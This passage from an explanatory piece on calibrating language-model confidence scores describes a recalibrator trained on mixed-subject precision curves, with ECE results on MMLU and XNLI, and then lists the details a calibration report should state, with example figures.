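Its output is a precision curve, which gives the share of answers above a confidence threshold that are correct. The developer can convert this into accuracy within a bin. If 100 answers have a confidence above 0.8 and 85% of them are right, and 60 have a confidence above 0.9 and 95% of those are right, then the 40 answers in between include 85 − 57 = 28 right ones, an accuracy of 70%.

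The recalibrator was trained using the true precision curves of 20,000 mixtures of labelled questions, each combining different subjects in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. Training penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because accepting too many wrong answers is usually the worse mistake.

| Model and questions | ECE, no correction | Temperature from 20 labels | Recalibrator, no target labels |
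|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

The recalibrator also set confidence thresholds meant to give 90% precision. On MMLU, it reached that precision in 85% of the mixtures, compared with 64% for a single curve from the pooled data. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages. On XNLI domains left out of its training data, the recalibrator reached 90% precision in 74% of the mixtures, compared with 63% for the pooled curve.

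The recalibrator works much like reweighting, since it identifies the mix of subjects and uses the model's past accuracy on each. It therefore can't detect when the model does worse on users' biology questions than on the benchmark's. The tests used older models and only questions with fixed options. A developer could use the recalibrator to adjust confidence when a user changes subject, but would still need graded answers to check the result.

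### What a calibration report should state

A reader can judge a calibration figure only if the report describes the queries it covers and how the developer produced the figure. GitHub recorded the prompt, model, data version and system configuration for every evaluation run, and a calibration report needs the same details. The table shows what a report on the running example might contain.

| Item | Example |
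|---|---|
| Population | Queries to the public assistant that have checkable answers, counted by query |
| Dates | Traffic from September 2026, graded in October |
| Exclusions | Business accounts, users who opted out, and the number of answers that graders could not resolve |
| System and confidence signal | Model version, system prompt and tools; confidence stated in words, requested as in the product |
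| Weights | 3.5 for everyday benchmark questions and 0.375 for obscure ones, without clipping |
| Effective sample size | Benchmark: 231 at confidence 0.9 and 184 at 0.5. Target labels: 272 and 128, from almost as many users |
| Accuracy with 95% intervals | 83% (79% to 88%) at 0.9 and 48% (40% to 57%) at 0.5 |
| ECE | 5.2 points; a calibrated model would average about 2.1 by chance with this sample |
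| Failed predictions | The weighted benchmark predicted 91.5% at 0.9 |
| Untested assumptions | Excluded users resemble the others, the mix of questions stays the same after September, and the graders' errors are negligible |
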